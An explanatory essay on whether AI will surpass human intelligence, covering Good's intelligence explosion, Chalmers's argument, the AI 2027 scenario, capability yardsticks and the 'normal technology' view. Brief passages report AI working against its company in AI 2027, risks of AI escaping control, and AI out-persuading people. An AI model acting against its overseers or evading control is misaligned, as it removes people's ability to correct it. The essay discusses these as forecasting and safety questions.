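# Whether AI systems may surpass human intelligence, and what that would mean for law and the economy

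## What surpassing human intelligence would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work for which people need thought. Computers have outdone people at particular tasks for decades, first at arithmetic and later at chess. Surpassing human intelligence would mean outdoing people across most intellectual work, including scientific research and running companies. Some AI developers expect this soon. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told a summit in India in February 2026 that early versions of such systems could be a couple of years away. He suggested that data centres could hold more intellectual capacity than human minds do by the end of 2028, Forbes India reported.

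Arguments about statements like Altman's often run four claims together:

- AI will reach human level, meaning that it does most intellectual work about as well as skilled people.
- AI will go far beyond that level.
- People will be unable to understand AI that has gone far beyond them.
- Institutions built for human minds, such as courts, markets and tax offices, will stop working.

The claims that AI will surpass human professionals, that people will be unable to check its results, and that institutions will fail each need their own evidence. AI could match a good professional and then stay near that level for decades. A system could also far exceed people and still produce results they can check. Finding a mathematical proof may take genius, but an ordinary program can check every step if the proof is written in a computer language designed for this. And institutions could fail without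 any superhuman AI. A small-claims court works partly because filing a claim takes someone an afternoon. If AI of ordinary intelligence can draft a competent filing for a few pence, the court could receive more claims than it can handle.

### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician Alan Turing argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) that once machines could think, they would probably soon surpass people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The paper was a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society.

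Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machine intelligence could keep increasing after it surpassed human intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

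Good's argument starts with a machine defined as far more intelligent than people, so it cannot show that AI will reach that level. The argument also leaves open how much better each successor would be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, and every later gain is half the one before. Even if redesign continued forever, the machines would level off about 21 per cent above the first one. An explosion requires gains that stay large enough as the easy improvements run out, and whether they would is a question of fact.

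The claim about understanding owes most to the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that events after this point would be unpredictable mostly by analogy, comparing people's relation to the new minds with animals' relation to people, and by citing science-fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. He still discussed possible outcomes, including human extinction and a world with niches for machines of merely human ability. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) were already arguing with him on a mailing list about whether people could understand such minds.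 People may also understand a system without being able to predict everything it does. A weak chess player cannot foresee a champion's moves, but can follow many of them afterwards and can predict who will win.

### Speed, number and quality

"Far beyond human level" is ambiguous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them.

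A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, a lawyer's working year of 1,800 hours would take eleven minutes. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing group. Bostrom gives the example of a planet like Earth with a million times as many people. A quality superintelligence does things that people cannot do in practice at any speed, just as people do things that chimpanzees cannot. Vinge had made a similar distinction between "weak" superhumanity, which is only fast, and the "strong" kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight.

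The distinction matters for the claim about understanding because a person with enough time could follow any single step in the work of systems that are merely fast or numerous, even if nobody could read all of it. Only quality superintelligence might take steps that no person could follow. Altman's comparison between data centres and human minds is about quantity, so it could come true even if no single system were cleverer than a good scientist.

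*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from the effective altruism community, objects that Bostrom never settles on a definition of intelligence and uses three different conceptions of it. This is a fair caution against inferring, for example, that a system skilled at designing software will also be skilled at persuading voters, because evidence of one skill is weak evidence of the other.

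### A million copies of one expert

Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture, but AI could have large effects without it. Suppose an AI system were exactly as good as one competent chemist or tax lawyer, but ran at ten times human speed. If its owner ran a million copies, they would run for the equivalent of ten million human years in each calendar year. Because the copies would not sleep or take holidays, this would equal nearly fifty million human working years.

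Some armies and civil services already employ more than a million people, but a million copies of an AI system would differ from them in training, aims and speed. A human organisation spends years training each specialist, and its specialists vary, whereas an AI specialist could be trained once and copied as many times as the available computers could run. Employees also have aims of their own, which is a large part of why employers need contracts, supervisors and auditors. The guide to Bostrom's chapter notes that duplicates could have well-aligned goals, and that some kinds of AI could share memories, so the other copies could know within hours what one had learned. Organisations also act more slowly than the people in them. A shop assistant can respond to a theft at once, but the company may need months to change its procedures. Copies working at ten times human speed could complete a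 fortnight's internal consultation in about a day and a half, and if a regulator gave them thirty days to reply to a letter, they would have the equivalent of three hundred days to work on the answer.

There are limits to what many copies of an AI system could achieve. Copies share their errors, so agreement among a million of them is much weaker evidence than a second opinion from someone with different training. Some tasks can't be divided usefully. The guide gives the example of ten people looking for one fact online, who find it only a little sooner than one person would. More copies would not speed up chemical reactions or court hearings either. Adding researchers may also bring poor returns. One commenter under the guide reported counting significant scientific advances and finding that output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much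 as the number of scientists grew. He posted no data, and another commenter replied that early scientists had taken the easy discoveries. On either account, a million extra researchers would produce far less than a million times the results, though they would still be unlike any institution that present law has had to deal with.

### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI at human level, but its definitions differ enough that a system could meet one and not another. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia's definition requires AI to "match or surpass human capabilities across virtually all cognitive tasks". A system that did 60 per cent of paid work better than people but could not do the rest would be AGI only under OpenAI's definition. If a system with no body equalled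 people at every cognitive task but surpassed them at none, it would meet Wikipedia's definition but not OpenAI's, which requires it to outperform people.

The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, met OpenAI's definition. *Planned Obsolescence*, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, replied that people still do useful cognitive things that the model could not, such as managing a profitable vending machine. Wording also affects forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so much of that 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were phrased.

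The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reworded the automated coder milestone, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reworded the superhuman AI researcher milestone.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
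| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Its lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

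Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field of intellectual work. The "twice the lead" test is meant to define "far" exactly. For researchers, the AI Futures Project measures skill in standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of spread. If the best researcher is 3 above the median, a superintelligent one must be 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 above it. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 reaches 3, and about one in nine billion billion reaches 9. The definition therefore relies on hypothetical researchers drawn from parallel Earths, and nobody could check it against real people. Other writers use a much lower threshold. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi applies "superintelligence" to a system that can fully automate AI research, which is listed in the table as the superhuman AI researcher.

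That milestone matters because it repairs part of Good's argument. A machine only has to be good at AI research to start improving machines, even if it doesn't surpass people at everything. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. It becomes an intelligence explosion if each round of progress comes faster than the last. Suppose AI systems are improving themselves, and their ability, on some agreed scale, first doubles in twelve months. If each later doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before, the result is an explosion, and all the doublings would fit inside forty months (12 ÷ 0.3) if physical limits did not intervene. If each takes 20 per cent longer, the systems are still improving themselves, but the tenth doubling alone takes about five years.

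### What the two main yardsticks measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate such as 50 or 80 per cent. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the first version. METR's researchers combined three sets of tasks, ranging from one-second fragments of software work to problems that occupy an expert for eight hours. They used the time a human expert needs as the measure of difficulty, and ran each model on the tasks. A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and a curve through the results shows where it crosses 50 per cent. The curve has the form

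p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50 per cent horizon and β the steepness of the fall. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1, success reaches 80 per cent only on tasks a quarter as long, so a four-hour horizon at 50 per cent shrinks to one hour at 80. The hours are the person's throughout, and the machine may finish in minutes.

The original tasks came from software, reasoning and simple arithmetic, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR rated them for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The two harder sets averaged 3.2, and no task in them scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Few if any of the tasks involved dealing with other people. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the resulting gap between horizons and real work is large and growing.

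The horizon scale also has no point that marks human level. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear what horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. A system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Because the scale is measured in human working time, a task that no person can do has no length, so the scale cannot cover the tasks needed to test whether a system has gone far beyond people.

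A capabilities index combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, publishes one. Epoch AI estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, much as examiners do when candidates have taken different exams. A model's expected result on a test is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The index can then place models that have some tests in common on the same scale, even if one of them never took the hardest tests.

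Estimates of a model's ability become less reliable once it has outgrown the tests, because its scores barely change and a few faulty questions can move the estimate a long way. With a set to 1, a model 2 points above a test's difficulty scores 88 per cent, one 4 points above scores 98, and one 6 points above scores 99.8. Anthropic keeps its own index, built mostly from tests with clear goals and checkable results, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). When METR varied the assumptions about difficulty, its estimate of the index's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. The points also have no natural meaning, so a score twice as high does not indicate twice the intelligence.

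Both yardsticks measure how well a model performs on set tasks. They don't measure how many copies a company can afford to run, whether people can follow the work, or whether a court could cope with it. They are therefore mainly relevant to the claim that AI will reach human level. Applying them to the other claims requires further argument.

### Three views

Those who expect a rapid rise think AI will take over AI research and then far surpass people within a few years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that AI's effects over the next decade would exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. Those who expect slow change may accept that AI can achieve striking results in the laboratory, but they think it will affect society only as fast as firms, professions and laws reorganise around it. Such reorganisation has usually taken decades, which leaves institutions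 time to adapt. Sceptics about present methods think that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, lack something that human-level intelligence requires, and that more chips and data will not supply it.

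## The case for a rapid rise past human level

Those who expect a rapid rise think human ability is one point on a scale that extends far above it. Good made the original argument for such a rise in a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers restated it as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued from three premises:

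- **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises are true, there will be superintelligence. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades, so his argument can't support a forecast for any particular year. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a ban, that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

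Chalmers gives two arguments that AI can match human intelligence. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulation could behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Both arguments are about what is possible, and neither gives a date. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

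Whether AI can be extended past human level depends on how people build the first human-level system. Some methods are hard to extend. Making a brain simulation more exact, for example, does not make it cleverer than the brain it copies. Chalmers expected machine learning, the method behind today's language models, to be easy to extend, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Anyone who rejects the premise that AI can be extended past human level would have to think that humans are already at or near a peak of intelligence, or that their ability to create intelligence happens to run out at their own level. Chalmers found neither very plausible.

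Amplification carries Good's reasoning. Let G be some measure of ability, such as skill at programming, and suppose that a system with more of it can build successors with proportionately more of it. If the first machine has δ times its makers' ability, then

G(next system) ≥ δ × G(present system)

and after n generations the ability is at least δⁿ times what the human makers had. With δ at 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. With δ at 1.5 it takes 12.

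Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis, and he thinks it is the most crucial one in the argument. It fails if each gain is smaller than the last, as in the earlier example where the machines levelled off at 21 per cent. In its defence, he argues that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who could design nothing of importance. This is good evidence that small differences in ability can have large effects, but weaker evidence that the effects stay large as the easier ideas run out.

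In a piece published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused during a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper defines them, but only by comparison with people, and it assumes that intelligence is a single measurable thing. He therefore offers a version of his argument without that assumption. It requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the others people care about. Chalmers considers the strength of this link an open question, but he finds it easier to believe that an explosion in programming skill would lead to better science than to happiness.

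The main disputes about AI's future turn on different parts of this argument:

| Part of the argument | What people dispute |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Whether language models can reach human level or lack something essential |
| Extension | Whether systems that learn from human work can go beyond it |
| Amplification | Whether AI researchers would keep finding improvements as ideas get harder and computing power stays scarce |
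| Link between abilities | Whether skill at AI research, or at tests, brings skill at ordinary work |
| Absence of defeaters | Whether companies or governments will stop or slow the research |

Someone who expects slow change could accept every part, because Chalmers concludes only that superintelligence will exist.

### Why human level may not be a stopping point

Chalmers argues that evolution is unlikely to have recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and a data centre has neither constraint. AI systems could also think faster than humans, be copied and share memory. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts numbers on these advantages. Its fictional AI company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of one system at about 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 15 million years of thinking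 at human speed every year. The next system has 400,000 copies that share a memory bank.

Faster computers could also speed up the design of still faster ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 1996 that computing speed doubles every two years of designers' working time. If the designers ran on computers, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so all the doublings would fit inside four years. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's essay is now labeled "obsolete". Besides physical limits, the argument faces a more ordinary obstacle, since a chip factory does not run faster when the chip's designer thinks faster.

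Chess shows what can happen after machines reach human level. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the weaker side's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the gap in points. The best human players have ratings a little above 2,800, and lists of chess programs put the strongest at around 3,600, so take a gap of 750. Then 10^(750/400) is about 75, and E is 1/76, or about 1.3 per cent. Over a hundred games, the person could hope for two or three draws.

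That figure is rough because people earn their ratings mostly against people, and programs earn theirs mostly against programs. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would not change the predictions for games between programs, but it would widen the apparent gap between programs and people by 200. Only many games between the two groups could establish the true gap, and top players seldom play serious games against programs. Programs are clearly stronger, though. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have improved greatly since.

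The best human chess was far below the best possible chess. The same may be true of science or business, but chess is weak evidence for it, because a chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn each result immediately, while nobody can run a company a million times to see which strategy works. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that small systems can become superhuman at particular games with few resources, but that general-purpose systems seem to need more data and computing power than people do to learn the same skills.

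### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* describes month by month how a machine could come to design its successor, which Chalmers doesn't explain. The key measure is how much faster OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

| Date in the scenario | What the AI can do | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Write code under careful management | 1.5 times as fast |
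| January 2027 | Engineer experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Outdo the best human coder, quickly and cheaply | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with some human direction | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Outdo every human at AI research | 50 times |

In the scenario AI 2027, coding is automated first because computers can check code quickly, which makes the skill easy to train. By March 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and someone still has to decide which ones are worth running.

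AI 2027 calls the ability to judge which experiments are worth running "research taste". It is hard to train because examples are few and a researcher may wait a long time to learn whether an idea was good. In its scenario, OpenBrain's AI has about as much taste in January 2027 as a scientist at the 25th percentile of the company's staff. The company then uses its automated coders to build large numbers of practice problems. In each one, a thousand copies of the AI get a few hundred chips and a research challenge, and they score more points for more impressive results. As its taste improves, the AI chooses better experiments, which in turn produce a better AI. By September each copy is a better researcher than any human, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

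In the scenario, a new system becomes a superintelligent AI researcher in November. It has had no special training in most other fields but can teach itself quickly, and superintelligence at every cognitive task follows in December. This step relies on a very strong form of Chalmers's link between abilities, because skill at AI research has to turn into skill at everything else within about a month.

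The scenario allows for bottlenecks. Those 15 million years of thinking per year speed up algorithmic progress only fiftyfold, because the company is short of computing power for experiments. The authors estimate that better algorithms have supplied only about half of AI progress, with more computing power supplying the rest, so a fourfold speed-up in algorithms roughly doubles the overall pace. To date each milestone, they estimate how long people would take to reach it from the previous one without AI, then adjust for AI's help. A step that would take people four years takes about two months with a 25-fold speed-up. The dates are therefore only as reliable as the estimated speed-ups, and the authors describe their fourfold figure as an uncertain best guess.

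AI 2027 also has to explain why nobody stops. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the AI is working against the company, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to carry on. In another ending, the company slows down. Chalmers had heard similar reasoning from cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that the government would not prevent the development of such AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. He still thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a decision by people, or by the machines themselves, not to build such AI.

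### Who holds the view now

Several prominent people stated the view more strongly in November 2026, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland responded with a new forecast, which Zvi quotes. They and their co-forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Lifland added that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

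Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave three days of talks that month. Speaking for himself, he said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones. He wants a pause until developers are much better at securing AI systems and making them pursue the aims people intend. His warning is alarming but imprecise, since "a reasonable chance" could mean 5 per cent or 40.

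Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing what would happen if the trend continued without obstacles. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also quotes her view that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

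Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" after an announcement that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics (The News International, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, 2026). He argued that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than that proof, so models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of it. This follows only if AI research is hard in the same way as mathematics. A mathematician can test a proof by reasoning alone, but an AI researcher often has to run an expensive experiment and wait for the result. Wang accepts that physical experiments, data and feedback hold back many fields, but he treats these as practical problems that AI will overcome.

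Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* (2026). In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that over the previous four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He portrays political institutions as very slow by comparison.

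These people are not independent sources. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra were responding to the same METR report, from which Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. Cotra said the debate most urgently needed far more and better concrete evidence. Wang and Amodei help run companies that sell AI, so they have a reason to describe it as powerful, though it is less clear why a company would want to advertise that its product might escape control.

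Most people who worry about extreme risks from AI are more guarded. Mother Jones reports a consensus even among them that such risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under", and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. The philosopher David Thorstad finds that only "a nontrivial minority" of AI researchers in general endorse the idea of an intelligence explosion.

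### What would count against it

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they made their predictions concrete so that people could judge years later who was right. In spring 2026, they estimated in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that real progress was running at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Slower progress would make the scenario's dates wrong without refuting its mechanism. The mechanism would be in doubt if companies fully automated their coding and progress hardly sped up, or if AI systems then went years without acquiring research taste.

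Zvi says that unless someone acts to slow AI down, he will be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2028. He adds that the forecast could fail if the estimates of acceleration are wrong, research hits a bottleneck, or the results matter less than people expect.

A deliberate pause would make any such test inconclusive, because the forecasts assume that nobody slows the work. Chalmers tried to limit which exceptions, or "defeaters", his argument allows, since his conclusion would be almost trivial if they included anything that prevents an intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns would therefore count against his argument, but a ban would not. He accepts that resource limits could be classified either way. Since computing power is the main bottleneck in *AI 2027*, forecasters would need to say in advance whether a chip shortage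 would excuse a missed date.

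## The case for slow change

The decisive steps in *AI 2027* all take place inside one company, whereas those who expect slow change look at what happens after an AI system is released. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they kept "normal" to signal their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to history.

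### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion follows as people and firms adopt the products and reorganise around them. The economy changes only in the last two stages, which can be slow even when invention is fast.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. "Against Predictive Optimization" lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models are harder to test. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for example, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of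 its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions were partly based on the doctor's own diagnosis.

Products also have to learn from use. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Better cars could drive in more conditions and so collect better data, but developers could not let them crash millions of times. In offices, much of what staff know is not written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation, and privacy rules may stop it from applying those lessons elsewhere.

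Some of these limits are choices. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, AI may discover drugs faster while clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster too. A forecast of slow change therefore depends partly on politics, and it could be wrong if a government reforms its institutions quickly.

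### How factories took up electricity

The standard example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity started to grow quickly only then.

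Factory owners had little reason to switch to electricity quickly. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around the shafts. Workers gained more autonomy, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained people. Industries had no plan for these changes and worked them out by experiment.

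The comparison holds where a firm adds AI to a process designed for people. If an insurer's AI can assess a claim in a minute but the file then waits a week for a manager's signature, customers will hardly notice the difference. To settle claims much faster, the insurer would have to change who may approve them, and perhaps persuade its regulator to accept the change.

The analogy between AI and factory electrification does not hold for equipment. A factory owner had to buy motors and often a new building, whereas most offices already have computers and an internet connection. AI can also do some of the reorganising itself, such as rewriting the software that a process depends on, which electric motors could not. AI models also improve every few months, which could speed up adoption or tempt firms to wait for the next model.

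*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first, but that it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is logically correct. Electricity and computers show that useful inventions can take decades to pay off, but neither could do the research that improved it.

### How far adoption has got

Counting users makes adoption look further along than it is. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images. Most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Generative AI had reached that share of adults within two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent, but a computer cost much more than a chatbot.

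The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to its current question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is about six percentage points a year. The electric motor's share of factory power grew by a little over two points a year between 1899 and 1920, so AI is spreading faster on this rough comparison. But the survey counts a firm as an AI user however little it uses AI, while the motor figures measure how much of the factories' power came from motors.

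*The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. The history of electrification would lead one to expect such a rise in use without more profit. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add only about 1 per cent to American output over ten years is also consistent with slow change.

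These figures are only weak evidence against a rapid rise, though. People who expect a rapid rise think the largest effects will come after AI has automated AI research, so they would also expect modest figures in 2026. The figures are stronger evidence against predictions that existing AI would quickly replace most office workers.

### Why people might stay in control

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate about control. They focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who are using AI, and find no useful sense in which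 AI alone is more intelligent than those people.

Chess fits this argument poorly, because a person working with a chess program can hardly improve on its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the program's speed of calculation and think few real tasks resemble chess. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people keep control of the whole system.

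To keep people in control of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from safety engineering and computer security, such as audits, alarms, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a system can reach. For example, a company might let an AI agent pay invoices from an account that never holds more than £5,000, so that it knows the most a mistake could cost. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring human approval for every decision would either lead people to approve decisions without checking them or leave careful firms losing to careless ones. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

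Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets to reward control, because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But passengers and regulators notice car crashes, whereas a firm whose AI harms strangers in less visible ways may face no consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often competed by cutting safety until regulation stopped them. Their analysis excludes military AI.

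They also attach a condition to their optimism about control. They say control is much easier if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made this condition testable. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that so much depends on chance in both fields that trained people already perform nearly as well as possible. They admitted that it was unclear how much to allow for small human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

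Results in 2025 from Metaculus, a forecasting site where people and AI systems answer the same questions, were consistent with the prediction. An AI system from Mantic, a British start-up, finished eighth in that summer's Metaculus Cup, ahead of most of the human entrants. But a group of professional forecasters clearly outperformed AI systems in a Metaculus comparison in the second quarter of 2025. Both results are more than a year old and predate much stronger models, so they cannot show that the prediction still holds.

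The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to the case for slow change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the same AI, it still led by 4.1 points.

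AI's lead in persuasion disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while a human debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but only about 12 when slowed down. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Human slowness seems to explain most or all of AI's advantage in persuasion by text, though Narayanan and Kapoor had called it irrelevant in most areas.

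In another of the experiments, participants talked to AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

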